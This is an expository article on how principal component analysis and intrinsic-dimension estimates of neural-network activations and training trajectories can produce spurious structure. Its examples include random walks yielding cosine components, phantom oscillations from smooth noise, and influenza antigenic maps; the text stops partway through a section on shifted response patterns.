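# False structure from principal component analysis and intrinsic-dimension estimates of neural network activations

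## Activations, principal components and intrinsic dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that describes data with many coordinates using the few directions along which the data vary most. Intrinsic-dimension methods estimate how many coordinates a data set needs, which may be fewer than it has. Researchers apply both to artificial neural networks, whose internal states are lists of thousands of numbers, too many to inspect by eye. PCA reduces a training run, or a language model's processing of a sentence, to a curve on a page, while a dimension estimate reduces it to a single number.

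PCA produces smooth, regular curves from some data that contain only accumulated noise, and an intrinsic-dimension estimate can rise or fall simply because the number of points in the sample changes. Distinguishing these artifacts from real properties of the network requires a few definitions and a little linear algebra.

### Activations and the series that researchers plot

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. At every layer an attention module brings in information from other token positions, a second module called an MLP works on each position separately, and the network adds both outputs to the running vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),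 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write this out as a sum. If one leaves aside some rescaling steps, the vector h at layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

so that h(ℓ) equals the token's initial vector, its embedding, plus everything the layers have written so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It carries two indices, layer and token position, which is why *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) speaks of a "sequence of sequences of vectors".

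A trajectory is an ordered series of vectors, and there are three common ways to get one from a network. The oldest in language research follows the activations at one layer across token positions. Barez and colleagues trace it to Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network (one that reads a word at a time and carries a state forward) as it processed a sentence. A second way follows one token through the layers, from embedding to output. A third follows the whole network over training steps, where the vector is usually the list of its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, credit this third technique to Lorch in 2016 and report that Li and colleagues later found most of the variance of such trajectories in the first two components.

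Neighbouring vectors resemble each other across training steps, layers and token positions, but for different reasons. A training step adds a small change to the current weights, and a layer adds its output to the residual stream, so both series are running sums. If each step is small compared with the total, neighbours in a running sum are similar regardless of what the steps contain. Token positions don't form a running sum, because a transformer starts each position from that token's own embedding. Any resemblance between neighbouring positions must come from another source, such as their shared context.

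### Principal component analysis

The centred data matrix X contains n vectors of d numbers each, one per row, with each column's mean subtracted from that column. The covariance matrix is XᵀX (X transposed, times X) divided by n. It has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. PC1 is the direction that captures the most variance. PC2 is the direction at right angles to PC1 that captures the most of what remains, and so on down. The coordinates that result are uncorrelated with one another, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, note in their review of the method. Each eigenvalue λ gives the variance along its own component, and the explained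 variance of component k is its share of the total:

λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

The division by n cancels out of these shares, so the formulas that follow leave it out.

PCA uses only the covariance matrix of the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this limitation with three data sets that share the same principal components: one bell-shaped cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA captures all the structure in the single cloud, but it describes the dinosaur, which is one continuous line, as two perpendicular directions of spread.

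For a neural network, d can be very large. The image-recognition network ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so the covariance matrix of its weights would have 25 million rows and 25 million columns, or more than 600 trillion entries. Multiplying in the other order gives the Gram matrix, XXᵀ, which has only n rows and n columns. With 1,000 saved training steps, it has a million entries. If each row of X is a moment in a trajectory, the entry in row s and column t is the inner product of the centred vectors at times s and t. It is positive if the two vectors lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides.

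The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose u is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with length 1 and eigenvalue λ above zero, so that XXᵀu = λu. Multiply both sides by Xᵀ:

XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu)

So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. It is not the zero vector, because its squared length is uᵀXXᵀu = λ. By the same argument with X and Xᵀ swapped, every non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX is also an eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

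The eigenvectors matter more than the eigenvalues here, because they are what people plot. A PCA plot shows the projection of each row of X onto a component. The component belonging to u, scaled to length 1, is v = Xᵀu/√λ, and the projections onto it are

Xv = XXᵀu/√λ = √λ u

The curve of PC1 against time is the first eigenvector of the Gram matrix multiplied by a constant, and each later component matches the corresponding eigenvector in the same way. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use this identity to work out the principal components of a random walk. It also means that the shape of the curve depends only on how similar the vectors at different times are to each other, not on which neurons or weights carry the variation.

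A trajectory of three points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), is enough to show the effect. After centring, XᵀX has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3. The three-by-three Gram matrix XXᵀ has eigenvalues 1, 1/3 and 0, and its first two eigenvectors are proportional to (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1). PC1 therefore rises steadily over time and explains 75% of the variance, while PC2 falls and then rises again. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a bend. The bend would be the same if the two steps lay along any two perpendicular directions in a million dimensions, because every inner product would be the same.

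The zero eigenvalue in this example follows from the number of points. N points in a space of more than N dimensions always lie in a flat subspace of N − 1 dimensions, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025). For example, in a transformer with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, one token's trajectory has 33 points, including the embedding, so it can occupy at most 32 linear dimensions, whatever the network is doing.

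### Linear dimension and intrinsic dimension

How many dimensions do the data occupy, then? Counting the non-zero eigenvalues is one answer, but it treats a direction with a trace of variance like one with half of it. Many researchers set a threshold instead and count the components needed to reach, say, 80% of the variance. The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

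If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. For eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, it is 10² / (36 + 9 + 1) = 100/46, or about 2.2, which is less than 3 because the data spread unevenly over the three directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio. Adding an eigenvalue of 0.01 to two eigenvalues of 1 raises the number of nonzero eigenvalues from two to three, but raises the participation ratio only from 2 to about 2.02.

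Both the strict count and the participation ratio measure linear dimension, the number of straight directions over which the data spread. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single angle locates any point on it, but it curves through a plane, so PCA finds two equal eigenvalues and the participation ratio is 2.

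A helix, the shape of a coil spring, spreads over three linear dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point. If a helix has radius 1, ten turns and a height of 2.45, points evenly spaced along it vary about equally in all three directions, and their participation ratio is 2.99. Stretching the helix to a height of 20 puts nearly all the variance along its axis and lowers the participation ratio to 1.06, but the intrinsic dimension is still 1. A participation ratio can therefore fall just because the data have stretched in one direction, with no loss of detail in the others.

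Neuroscientists have found this gap between intrinsic and linear dimension in real neural recordings. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021), which uses "embedding dimensionality" for linear dimension, describes work by Chaudhuri and colleagues on cells in the mouse brain that track head direction. The joint activity of those cells lay on a ring, and the position on the ring matched the direction of the head, so the intrinsic dimension was 1. But the ring twisted through the space of possible activity, and its linear dimension was much larger.

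One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to apply PCA to a small region of the data. A short enough piece of the helix is almost straight, so PCA on that piece alone gives one large eigenvalue and two small ones. Other estimators use the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. All these methods face the difficulty, noted by Binnie and colleagues, that a finite data set has no intrinsic dimension of its own. A curve that twists enough can pass through any finite set of points, so one could always call the data one-dimensional. Only the shape from which the points came has an intrinsic dimension, and an estimator has to infer that shape from a sample at some scale. If the scale is too small, there are too few points to work with, and if it is too large, the turns of the helix begin to merge.

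### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a pattern in the output of an analysis that also appears when the claimed structure is absent. The word "claimed" does real work in that definition. Suppose a plot of training shows the weights travelling along an arch, and someone concludes that training went through two phases with a turning point between them. If runs with no phases give the same arch, the arch is an artifact with respect to that claim. It may still be good evidence for something weaker, such as that neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones do. One can put this as a ratio:

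probability of the pattern if the structure is present / probability of the pattern if it is absent

When the ratio is close to 1, seeing the pattern should neither raise nor lower one's confidence in the structure. The training run may well have had two phases, but the arch is not evidence that it did.

*The Transformer Cookbook* explains that when theorists build transformers by hand, each layer typically writes only into components of the residual stream that are still zero. The steps of the resulting trajectory are therefore all perpendicular to one another. In a space of very many dimensions, the steps of a random walk, where each position is the last one plus an independent random vector, are also very nearly perpendicular. If the layers also write outputs of equal size, the Gram matrices of the two trajectories are almost identical, and PCA draws the same curves for both, even though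 the first trajectory comes from a working program in which every step has a purpose and the second is noise.

Most disputes over PCA plots and dimension estimates come down to which of three situations the data are in.

With noise, the data have no structure of the kind in question, and the method produces the pattern. The standard example is a random walk, which has no stages and no preferred direction, yet its principal components are cosine waves. A bend in the plot of a pure random walk therefore doesn't correspond to any event in the walk.

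*Misleading form.* The data do have a real pattern of similarity, and PCA draws it in a shape that invites the wrong reading. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a clean case. Imagine many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped rise and fall z(t), neuron i with its own strength aᵢ. There is one signal, and PCA finds one component. Now suppose the experimenters record the neurons in different sessions, so that each response starts slightly early or late by its own shift τᵢ. Then neuron i's response is

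aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bell curve. The slope now behaves like a second signal, and the terms that this approximation drops supply a third. PCA returns a family of wave-like components. The common response is real and so is the scatter in timing, but a reader who counts several signals, or sees an oscillation, has gone wrong. Language model activations that drift gradually along a text could go the same way: the drift would be a fact about the model, and the arch or loop that PCA made of it would add nothing.

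Structure is *used* when the pattern is in the data and the network's computation depends on it. A PCA plot cannot establish this dependence, because PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction may vary a great deal without affecting the output. Decoding a variable from the activity is not enough either. Jazayeri and Ostojic warn that an experimenter may decode a variable from a brain area although the brain itself does not rely on any such decoder. Intervention settles the question, and Barez and colleagues build it into their definition of a feature. A geometric structure in activation space counts as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Their example is a direction in the residual stream, found by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, along which one can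 push a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. They caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal.

A single plot can show both real and false structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein mention a random walk with constant drift, in which every step combines a random part with the same small push. Over a long walk, PC1 picks out the real direction of the drift, while the later components behave like those of a walk without drift.

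## Why the principal components of a random walk are cosines

In a space of many dimensions, the steps of a random walk are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the cosine waves follow from this. Two random steps of length 1 in d dimensions have an inner product of roughly 1/√d, which is about 0.01 when d is 10,000. The derivation treats this inner product as zero.

### From perpendicular steps to cosines

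Let the rows of X be the n positions of the walk, centred as before, and let G = XXᵀ be their Gram matrix. Let D be the matrix that turns a list of n numbers into its n − 1 successive differences. Multiplying X by D recovers the steps of the walk, because centring doesn't change the difference between two positions. The steps have length 1 and are perpendicular, so their inner products form the identity matrix I:

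DGDᵀ = I

Now write L for DᵀD. If u is a list of n numbers, then Lu has the entries

(Lu)ₜ = 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁

except at the two ends, where they are u₁ − u₂ and uₙ − uₙ₋₁. Mathematicians call L the Laplacian of a path graph, which is a row of n points with a link between each point and the next. Multiplying the equation for G by Dᵀ on the left and D on the right gives

LGL = L

L turns any constant list into zeros, so it has an inverse only on lists that average to zero. G also turns constant lists into zeros, because the data are centred. On lists that average to zero, we can cancel an L from each side of the equation, so G is the inverse of L there. This makes G the pseudo-inverse of L. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, and each non-zero eigenvalue of G is 1 divided by the matching eigenvalue of L.

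The eigenvectors of L are easy to check. Try the wave uₜ = cos(πk(t − ½)/n) for a whole number k. Since cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the two neighbours of uₜ add up to 2cos(πk/n) times uₜ, and so

(Lu)ₜ = (2 − 2cos(πk/n)) uₜ

The ends obey the same equation. The ½ in the formula makes the wave symmetric about each end, so an imaginary point u₀ before the first would equal u₁, and a point after the last would equal uₙ. The waves for k = 1 to n − 1 are therefore all the eigenvectors that G needs, with eigenvalues

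λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2cos(πk/n))

Plotted against time t, component k is the wave √(2λₖ/n) cos(πk(t − ½)/n). PC1 makes half a cycle over the whole walk, PC2 a full cycle, and PC3 a cycle and a half. For the three-point trajectory (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) (n = 3), the formula for λₖ gives eigenvalues of 1 and 1/3, which match the direct calculation.

If the steps are perpendicular and equal in length, this result is exact for a walk of any length. Onatski and Wang (2021) prove it differently in *Supplement to “Spurious Factor Analysis”*, using the singular values of the matrix that sums the steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use an approximation for long walks, replacing the differencing matrix with a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. All circulant matrices have sines and cosines as their eigenvectors, so the waves follow.

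The wrapping introduces an error at the ends of the walk. As Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark in a footnote, the circulant matrix exactly describes a walk that closes on itself. Waves on a closed loop must complete whole cycles, and they come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue. PC1 and PC2 of a closed walk therefore each explain 30% of the variance, and the walk projected onto them traces a circle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formulas for the ordinary, open walk contain half cycles, which match their simulations but don't follow from the circulant argument alone.

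Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also say that they are correcting an earlier derivation in Moore and Ahmed's 2017 paper on the evolution of influenza, *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*. The earlier paper is right on two of the points they name. It uses the path-graph matrix, and it gives the sum of the eigenvalues as (n² − 1)/6, which is correct for a centred walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein replace this with n(n + 1)/2, which is the sum for an uncentred walk. Dividing by it would give PC1 only 20% of the variance. They still get the right shares because they require the shares to add up to 1.

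PC1 is smooth even though each coordinate of the walk is jagged. It is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, and each coordinate's weight is proportional to how well its path matches half a cosine. Coordinates that rise where the cosine falls get negative weights. In the sum, the matching parts add up and the rest largely cancels, so with thousands of coordinates very little jaggedness is left.

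### Most of the variance falls on a few components

For a long walk and small k, 2 − 2cos(πk/n) is close to (πk/n)², so λₖ is close to n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues gives the explained variance:

share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

PC1 explains 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that the first two explain about 80%, as do Moore and Ahmed, but the formula gives 76%. It takes three components to pass 80% and twelve to reach 95%.

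The participation ratio comes out as a round number. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, and the sum of 1/k⁴ is π⁴/90, so

PR = (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 90/36 = 2.5

For a walk of n points, the exact participation ratio is 5(n² − 1)/(2n² + 7), which is always below 2.5. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, so a walk in a million dimensions has the same participation ratio as one in ten thousand, although every step goes in a new direction. The steps themselves have a participation ratio close to their number, so the concentration of variance comes from summing them.

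Economists met the same problem when using PCA to look for "factors", the common causes behind many economic series. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, show that a few components account for nearly all the variation in wandering series that have no common factor. The plot of the eigenvalues in descending order and the standard statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors then both suggest a small number. A high-dimensional random walk should therefore produce the sharp drop after the first few eigenvalues that many analysts read as a sign of low-dimensional structure.

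### Parabolas, cubics and loops

Write φ for π(t − ½)/n, an angle that grows from almost 0 to almost π during the walk. Component k is then proportional to cos kφ. Curves whose coordinates are sinusoids of different frequencies are Lissajous curves, and in this family the simplest ones are polynomials, because

cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1

cos 3φ = 4cos³φ − 3cos φ

If PC1 swings between −a and a, PC2 of a long walk swings half as far and PC3 a third as far. Substituting gives

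PC2 = PC1²/a − a/2

PC3 = 4PC1³/(3a²) − PC1

Plotting PC2 against PC1 therefore gives a parabola, and plotting PC3 against PC1 gives a cubic, an S-shaped curve with two turns. Bookstein (2016), in *Random walk as a null model for high-dimensional morphometrics of fossil series*, proved the parabola result for random walks in the measured shapes of fossils. He points out that the two components are uncorrelated but not independent. PC1 determines PC2, so the two aren't separate pieces of evidence.

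Plotting PC3 against PC2 gives a curve that crosses itself once, forming a loop. The crossing is where the points one sixth and five sixths of the way through the walk overlap, so the walk seems to return to an earlier state. In the full space, those two points are about 26 step lengths apart for a walk of 1,000 steps, compared with 32 between its two ends.

The approximations for long walks work well even at 33 points, the length of one token's trajectory through 32 layers. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all the others. The trajectory then occupies 32 linear dimensions, but PC1 explains 60.9% of the variance, PC2 15.3% and PC3 6.8%, and the participation ratio is 2.49. The first eleven components are enough to explain 95% of the variance.

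PC1 spans 5.2 step lengths, close to the true distance of 5.7 between the first and last points. PC2 moves one way until the 17th point, the output of layer 16, and then turns back. The turn falls in the middle because a full cycle of a cosine has its minimum there, so it doesn't show that the network does one kind of work in its first 16 layers and reverses it in the next 16. The argument also applies to random layer outputs in a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, because the typical inner product of two random unit vectors of that width is only 1/64.

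### How far the data can depart from a simple walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the formulas on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the gap between the predicted cosine and the simulated curve was mostly thinner than the plotted line. The predicted variance shares also matched the simulation, except for the last and smallest components, where n²/(π²k²) no longer approximates the exact eigenvalue well.

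The steps needn't be equally large in all directions for the cosines to appear. In a second simulation, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein drew the steps from a distribution with a random covariance matrix, so the steps varied much more in some directions than in others. They also reduced the space to 1,000 dimensions, the same as the number of steps. The curves became noisier but kept their shapes.

Their proof assumes many more dimensions than steps. Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, show that the ratio of the two doesn't matter. The effective rank of the steps has to be large instead. This is their total variance divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. Each component depends on the steps only through one weighted sum of them, with its own slowly varying weights. For the first few components to be clean cosines, only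 those few sums have to be perpendicular. A few random vectors in a hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, however long the walk is.

Simulations in the same paper support this, though for series with a weak pull towards their mean. A perfect match between PC1 and its predicted curve would score 1. The score typically fell short of 1 by about 0.2 with 20 dimensions, by less than 0.04 with 100 and by 0.003 with 1,000. These shortfalls were nearly the same whether the series had 50 time points or 1,000.

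When nearly all the movement is in two or three directions, the curves don't appear and the projection looks like an ordinary jagged random walk. PC1 still accounts for about 61% of the variance on average, as Moore and Ahmed found in simulations, but the figure varies more from walk to walk when there are fewer dimensions.

**Momentum.** Many training methods carry over a fraction γ of the last update into the next one. Adding this to the walk leaves the waves alone and changes the eigenvalues to

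λₖ = 1 / [(2 − 2cos(πk/n)) (1 + γ² − 2γcos(πk/n))]

The second factor is almost constant for slow waves and grows for fast ones, so momentum moves variance towards the first components. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the change only begins to matter around the 30th component. In a very long walk, the first components have the same shares of the variance as they do without momentum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found close agreement in simulations except at γ = 0.999, where an update's influence lasts about 1,000 steps, the length of the whole run.

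A small constant drift is enough to change the variance shares. Over n steps, the variance due to a drift of length m per step grows in proportion to m²n³/12, while the variance due to the random steps grows as n²/6. The two are equal when m² = 2/n. For 1,000 steps, that is a drift of 0.045, less than a twentieth of the random step length. This drift raises PC1's share of the variance from 61% to about 80%.

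The drift is hard to see in the shape of PC1, because a straight line and half a cycle of a cosine look very similar. It is easier to see in the plot of PC2 against PC1. When the drift dominates, PC1 is a straight line in time but PC2 is still a full cycle of a cosine, so the parabola turns into one cycle of a wave that flattens at both ends.

Near a minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, each step combines noise with a pull back towards the minimum. The standard model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the distance from the minimum shrinks by a fraction α before each random step. In two or three dimensions, the process keeps passing close to the minimum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that in very many dimensions it hardly ever does. It moves outwards like an ordinary random walk until the pull balances the noise, at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths,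 and then wanders over a sphere of that radius. For α = 0.01, the radius is about 7 step lengths and the outward phase lasts about 50 steps.

The eigenvalues of a long run are roughly

λₖ = 1 / (α² + (1 − α)(πk/n)²)

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write the frequency here as 2πk/n, which applies to a closed loop, although their formula for the free walk has πk/n. Components well above k = αn/π behave like those of a free walk. Components well below it all have about the same variance, 1/α², which destroys the curves. When several eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so small chance overlaps between the steps determine which mixtures PCA returns.

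In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a free walk. They began to deviate visibly at α = 0.001 and were unrecognisable at α = 0.1, where the formula puts about 30 components on the flat part. But a real valley is steeper in some directions than in others. The process wanders farthest in the flattest directions, so after enough steps they dominate the PCA, and the curves can persist even if the pull is strong in almost every other direction.

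Onatski and Wang worked out such a mixed case, in which the strength of the pull varies between coordinates from zero to 10/n. PC1's share of the variance falls from 61% to 38%, but the components are still waves. They also recount how economists came to notice the problem. In 2009 Harald Uhlig discussed a study that had extracted factors from 245 quarterly economic series. He generated artificial series that were equally persistent but independent of one another. Their "factors" explained almost the same amounts of variance as those in the study, and he first suspected a mistake in his code.

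False factors can appear even when the influence of each step is temporary, if it lasts long enough relative to the record. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, propose applying PCA to the errors in forecasting each series two years ahead. For a random walk in monthly data, each error is the sum of the last 24 steps, so neighbouring errors share 23 of them. Their simulations suggest that this method works well with 50 years of data, when 24 months are a small part of the record. For shorter records, they warn that false factors can reappear and recommend forecasting one year or one month ahead instead.

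Independent measurement noise at every time point hides the fast waves first. In their supplement, Onatski and Wang calculate the limit for a walk of n time points whose steps are w/n times the size of the noise. If there are as many dimensions as time points, PCA recovers wave k only if w is greater than πk. For example, with 1,000 time points and w = 10, each step is 1% of the size of the noise. Over the whole run, a coordinate typically moves only about a third of the size of the noise, so a plot of a single coordinate would not show the walk. PCA still recovers the first three waves, whose correlations with the ideal cosines are 0.95, 0.78 and 0.33. From the fourth wave on, the correlation is zero.

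### Several independent walks in one analysis

If m independent walks enter the same PCA as extra coordinates at the same times, they form one walk with more dimensions, and the result doesn't change. Stacking them as extra rows in the same space does change it. Steps from different walks are also perpendicular to each other, so if the analyst centres each walk separately, the Gram matrix has m copies of G along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every eigenvalue occurs m times.

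With m walks, the first m components share the 61% equally and the participation ratio is 2.5m, or 25 for ten walks. On each of these components, every walk follows the same half cosine, multiplied by its own factor. Plotting PC2 against PC1 therefore gives a straight line for each walk, at an angle that depends on chance overlaps. The full cosine first appears in component m + 1, so pooling many runs removes the parabola from the usual plot, but the artifact remains.

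Two random walks that leave from a common starting point form one walk of twice the length when joined at the start. If the analyst subtracts only the overall mean, the PCA plot shows a single parabola with one walk on each arm. The two walks therefore seem to head in opposite directions, although their directions in the full space are perpendicular.

With three walks, PC1 and PC2 measure the contrasts between them, and each explains 35% of the variance. The plot shows three straight rays at 120 degrees. Any three independent walks from one point would give this plot, but someone comparing three training runs could easily mistake it for evidence of three distinct solutions.

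### Influenza evolution as a random walk

Moore and Ahmed came to the subject through a dispute about dimension. Immunologists describe viruses and antibodies as points in an "antigenic space", where a short distance means that the antibodies work well against the virus. They measure this distance with a blood test. Influenza virus makes red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that recognise the virus prevent the clumping, so how far the antibodies can be diluted before the clumping returns shows how close the two are.

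In 2004 Derek Smith, Alan Lapedes and colleagues used such tests to map the H3N2 strain of influenza, with data from 1968 to 2003. They made the map by multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a table of measured distances as closely as possible. A two-dimensional map predicted measurements held back from the fit about as well as maps with more dimensions did. Smith and colleagues made no claim about the true dimension of the space, but readers could easily conclude from this result that it is small.

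To test that inference, Moore and Ahmed generated artificial viruses by a random walk in 100 dimensions, with antibodies scattered around them. They fitted maps of 2 to 20 dimensions to 90% of the distances and predicted the rest. Maps with more than two dimensions predicted no better, although the data had 100. Non-metric scaling, a version of the method that uses only the order of the distances, can compress the walk even further. In infinitely many dimensions, the distance between points i and j of a random walk is exactly proportional to √|i − j|, so evenly spaced points on a line reproduce the order of the distances perfectly.

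Moore and Ahmed offer two ways to tell a high-dimensional walk from a low-dimensional one. One is to compute the principal components on the first half of the walk and measure how much the second half varies along them. The later steps are independent of the earlier ones, so directions that had high variance by chance in the first half are not favored in the second. In a simulated walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions, the apparent dominance of PC1 largely disappeared, especially when they averaged over short pieces of the second half. In another walk, with ten times as much movement in 14 of the dimensions, the same procedure correctly showed that those 14 had more variance than the rest.

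The other test uses only distances. In a random walk with any number of dimensions, the average squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. Individual walks scatter around that line, but they scatter less when there are more dimensions. For one pair of points, the typical deviation is as large as the average in two dimensions but only 14% of it in 100. Moore and Ahmed averaged the H3N2 points within each year and found a very straight line. They then simulated 10,000 walks for each dimension they tried, and walks with fewer than ten dimensions rarely produced a line as straight. They think 30 or more dimensions are quite likely. Simulated walks that avoid their own past positions, a natural assumption for a virus escaping immunity, gave similar results.

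This is good evidence against a low-dimensional random walk, but it compares walks only with other walks, so a low-dimensional path of another kind could still fit. The abstract of the published version, by Moore, Ahmed and Antia (2018), is worded more carefully than the first paper and says that the blood-test data "would be consistent with a walk in very high dimensions".

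## Smooth noise, shifted patterns and ordered data

PCA returns waves whenever the similarity between two points in a series depends mainly on how far apart they are in time, in space or in a ranking. A random walk is one example, but the series need not be a running sum. Smooth noise that never drifts also gives waves.

### Why similarity that depends on separation gives waves

If the activity of many neurons is independent smooth noise, the Gram matrix divided by the number of neurons is close to the covariance matrix between time points. If the covariance between any two times r steps apart is c(r), this matrix is shift-invariant, meaning that all the entries on any one diagonal are equal.

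The eigenvectors are easiest to find if the series closes into a ring, with the last time point next to the first. Take a wave cos(ωt) that completes a whole number of cycles around the ring. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, at time s,

Σᵣ c(r) cos(ω(s + r)) = cos(ωs) × Σᵣ c(r) cos(ωr)

The sine terms cancel because c(r) equals c(−r). The wave therefore changes only by a constant factor, which makes it an eigenvector. The factor is its eigenvalue and equals the power spectrum of the series at the wave's frequency, which is the amount of variance the series has there.

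Any series of this kind has a power spectrum, whether or not it oscillates. A real rhythm appears in the spectrum as a peak at one frequency. In smooth noise, power falls steadily as frequency rises, without such a peak, so the slowest waves get the largest eigenvalues and become the first components.

On an ordinary series with two ends, the sum is cut short near each end, so the eigenvectors are only approximately sinusoids. After centring, component k makes about k half-cycles, as in a random walk. The spectrum determines how fast the variance falls from one component to the next. White noise, which is independent at every time point, has a flat spectrum and therefore no preferred waves. In 1/f noise, power is inversely proportional to frequency, so the variance of component k falls roughly as 1/k. The power of a random walk falls as the inverse square of frequency, which agrees with its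 1/k² rule.

The same reasoning works in more than one dimension. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) studies physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. Their principal components correspond to the grid's reciprocal lattice vectors, which label the waves that fit on it, and the eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the sampled states. Photographs behave similarly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Dyer and Kording note that finding Fourier components in the PCA of images led to some of the oldest theoretical insights into how the brain codes what it sees.

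### Smooth noise in numbers

Suppose the covariance is a bell curve,

c(r) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the correlation length, the separation at which the correlation has dropped to 0.61. Smoothing white noise with a Gaussian filter produces such a series. The power spectrum of a bell curve is another bell curve, so if ℓ is a fraction of the window, a wave with k half-cycles has an eigenvalue proportional to

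exp(−π²ℓ²k²/2)

For ℓ = 1/5, this gives 0.82, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.04 for the first four waves. Dividing each by the total gives PC1 55% of the variance, PC2 30% and PC3 11%. These figures ignore the ends of the window. Allowing for them changes the shares to about 52%, 30% and 12%, and gives a participation ratio of about 2.7.

These thousand neurons are independent of one another and have only their smoothness in common, yet three components explain about 95% of their variance. Someone who saw that result would probably conclude, wrongly, that the neurons share a few signals.

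The result depends heavily on the length of the window. If the same noise runs for 50 correlation lengths instead of five, PC1 explains only 5% of the variance, PC2 explains almost exactly as much, and the participation ratio rises to about 28. Cutting a long recording into short pieces can therefore make it look low-dimensional. The period of PC1 is always about twice the window's length, whereas the period of a real rhythm would stay the same if the window changed.

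Max Shinn named these waves "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). The paper, which is about neuroscience data, identifies two causes: smoothness and shifts in time or space. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations typically appear at several frequencies, one for each component, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. Shinn's code for the figures, published as *figures from pca paper* (2024), uses simulated 1/f noise and a branching manifold (a surface or curve that splits), as well as brain scans and electrical recordings from primates.

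Repeating the analysis on new data doesn't reveal the problem. If one splits the independent neurons into two groups, both groups are equally smooth and give the same waves. Shinn therefore warns that ordinary cross-validation, which checks whether a pattern found in one part of the data also describes the rest, does not detect phantom oscillations. The waves are a reproducible property of the covariance, but interpreting them as oscillations or shared signals is a mistake.

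Dyer and Kording compare PCA of smooth data to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow part of a signal and discards the fast part. Many different signals look alike after such filtering, and many data sets have similar leading components for the same reason. The components are therefore weak evidence about which process produced the data.

But the pattern can also be evidence against an artifact. *From Neurons to Neutrons* studies networks trained on nuclear physics, which learn a vector for each number of protons in a nucleus. In one network, the first two components of these vectors separate even numbers from odd ones. Proton numbers have a natural order, so smoothness alone could easily produce slow waves along it, but it could not easily produce an even–odd split. Alternation at every step is the fastest wave possible on a list of whole numbers, and smoothness gives that wave the least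 variance. The split is therefore better evidence of learned structure than the slower periodic pattern in the same plot.

### Shifted copies of one pattern

Shifts can produce waves even without noise, because the slope of a slightly shifted response acts as a second signal. The variance explained by the extra components depends on the size of the shifts.

Take neurons that all respond with the same bell curve of standard deviation w, each shifted by a random delay of standard deviation σ. If the delays also follow a bell curve and the window is long, each component has a fixed fraction of the variance of the one before:

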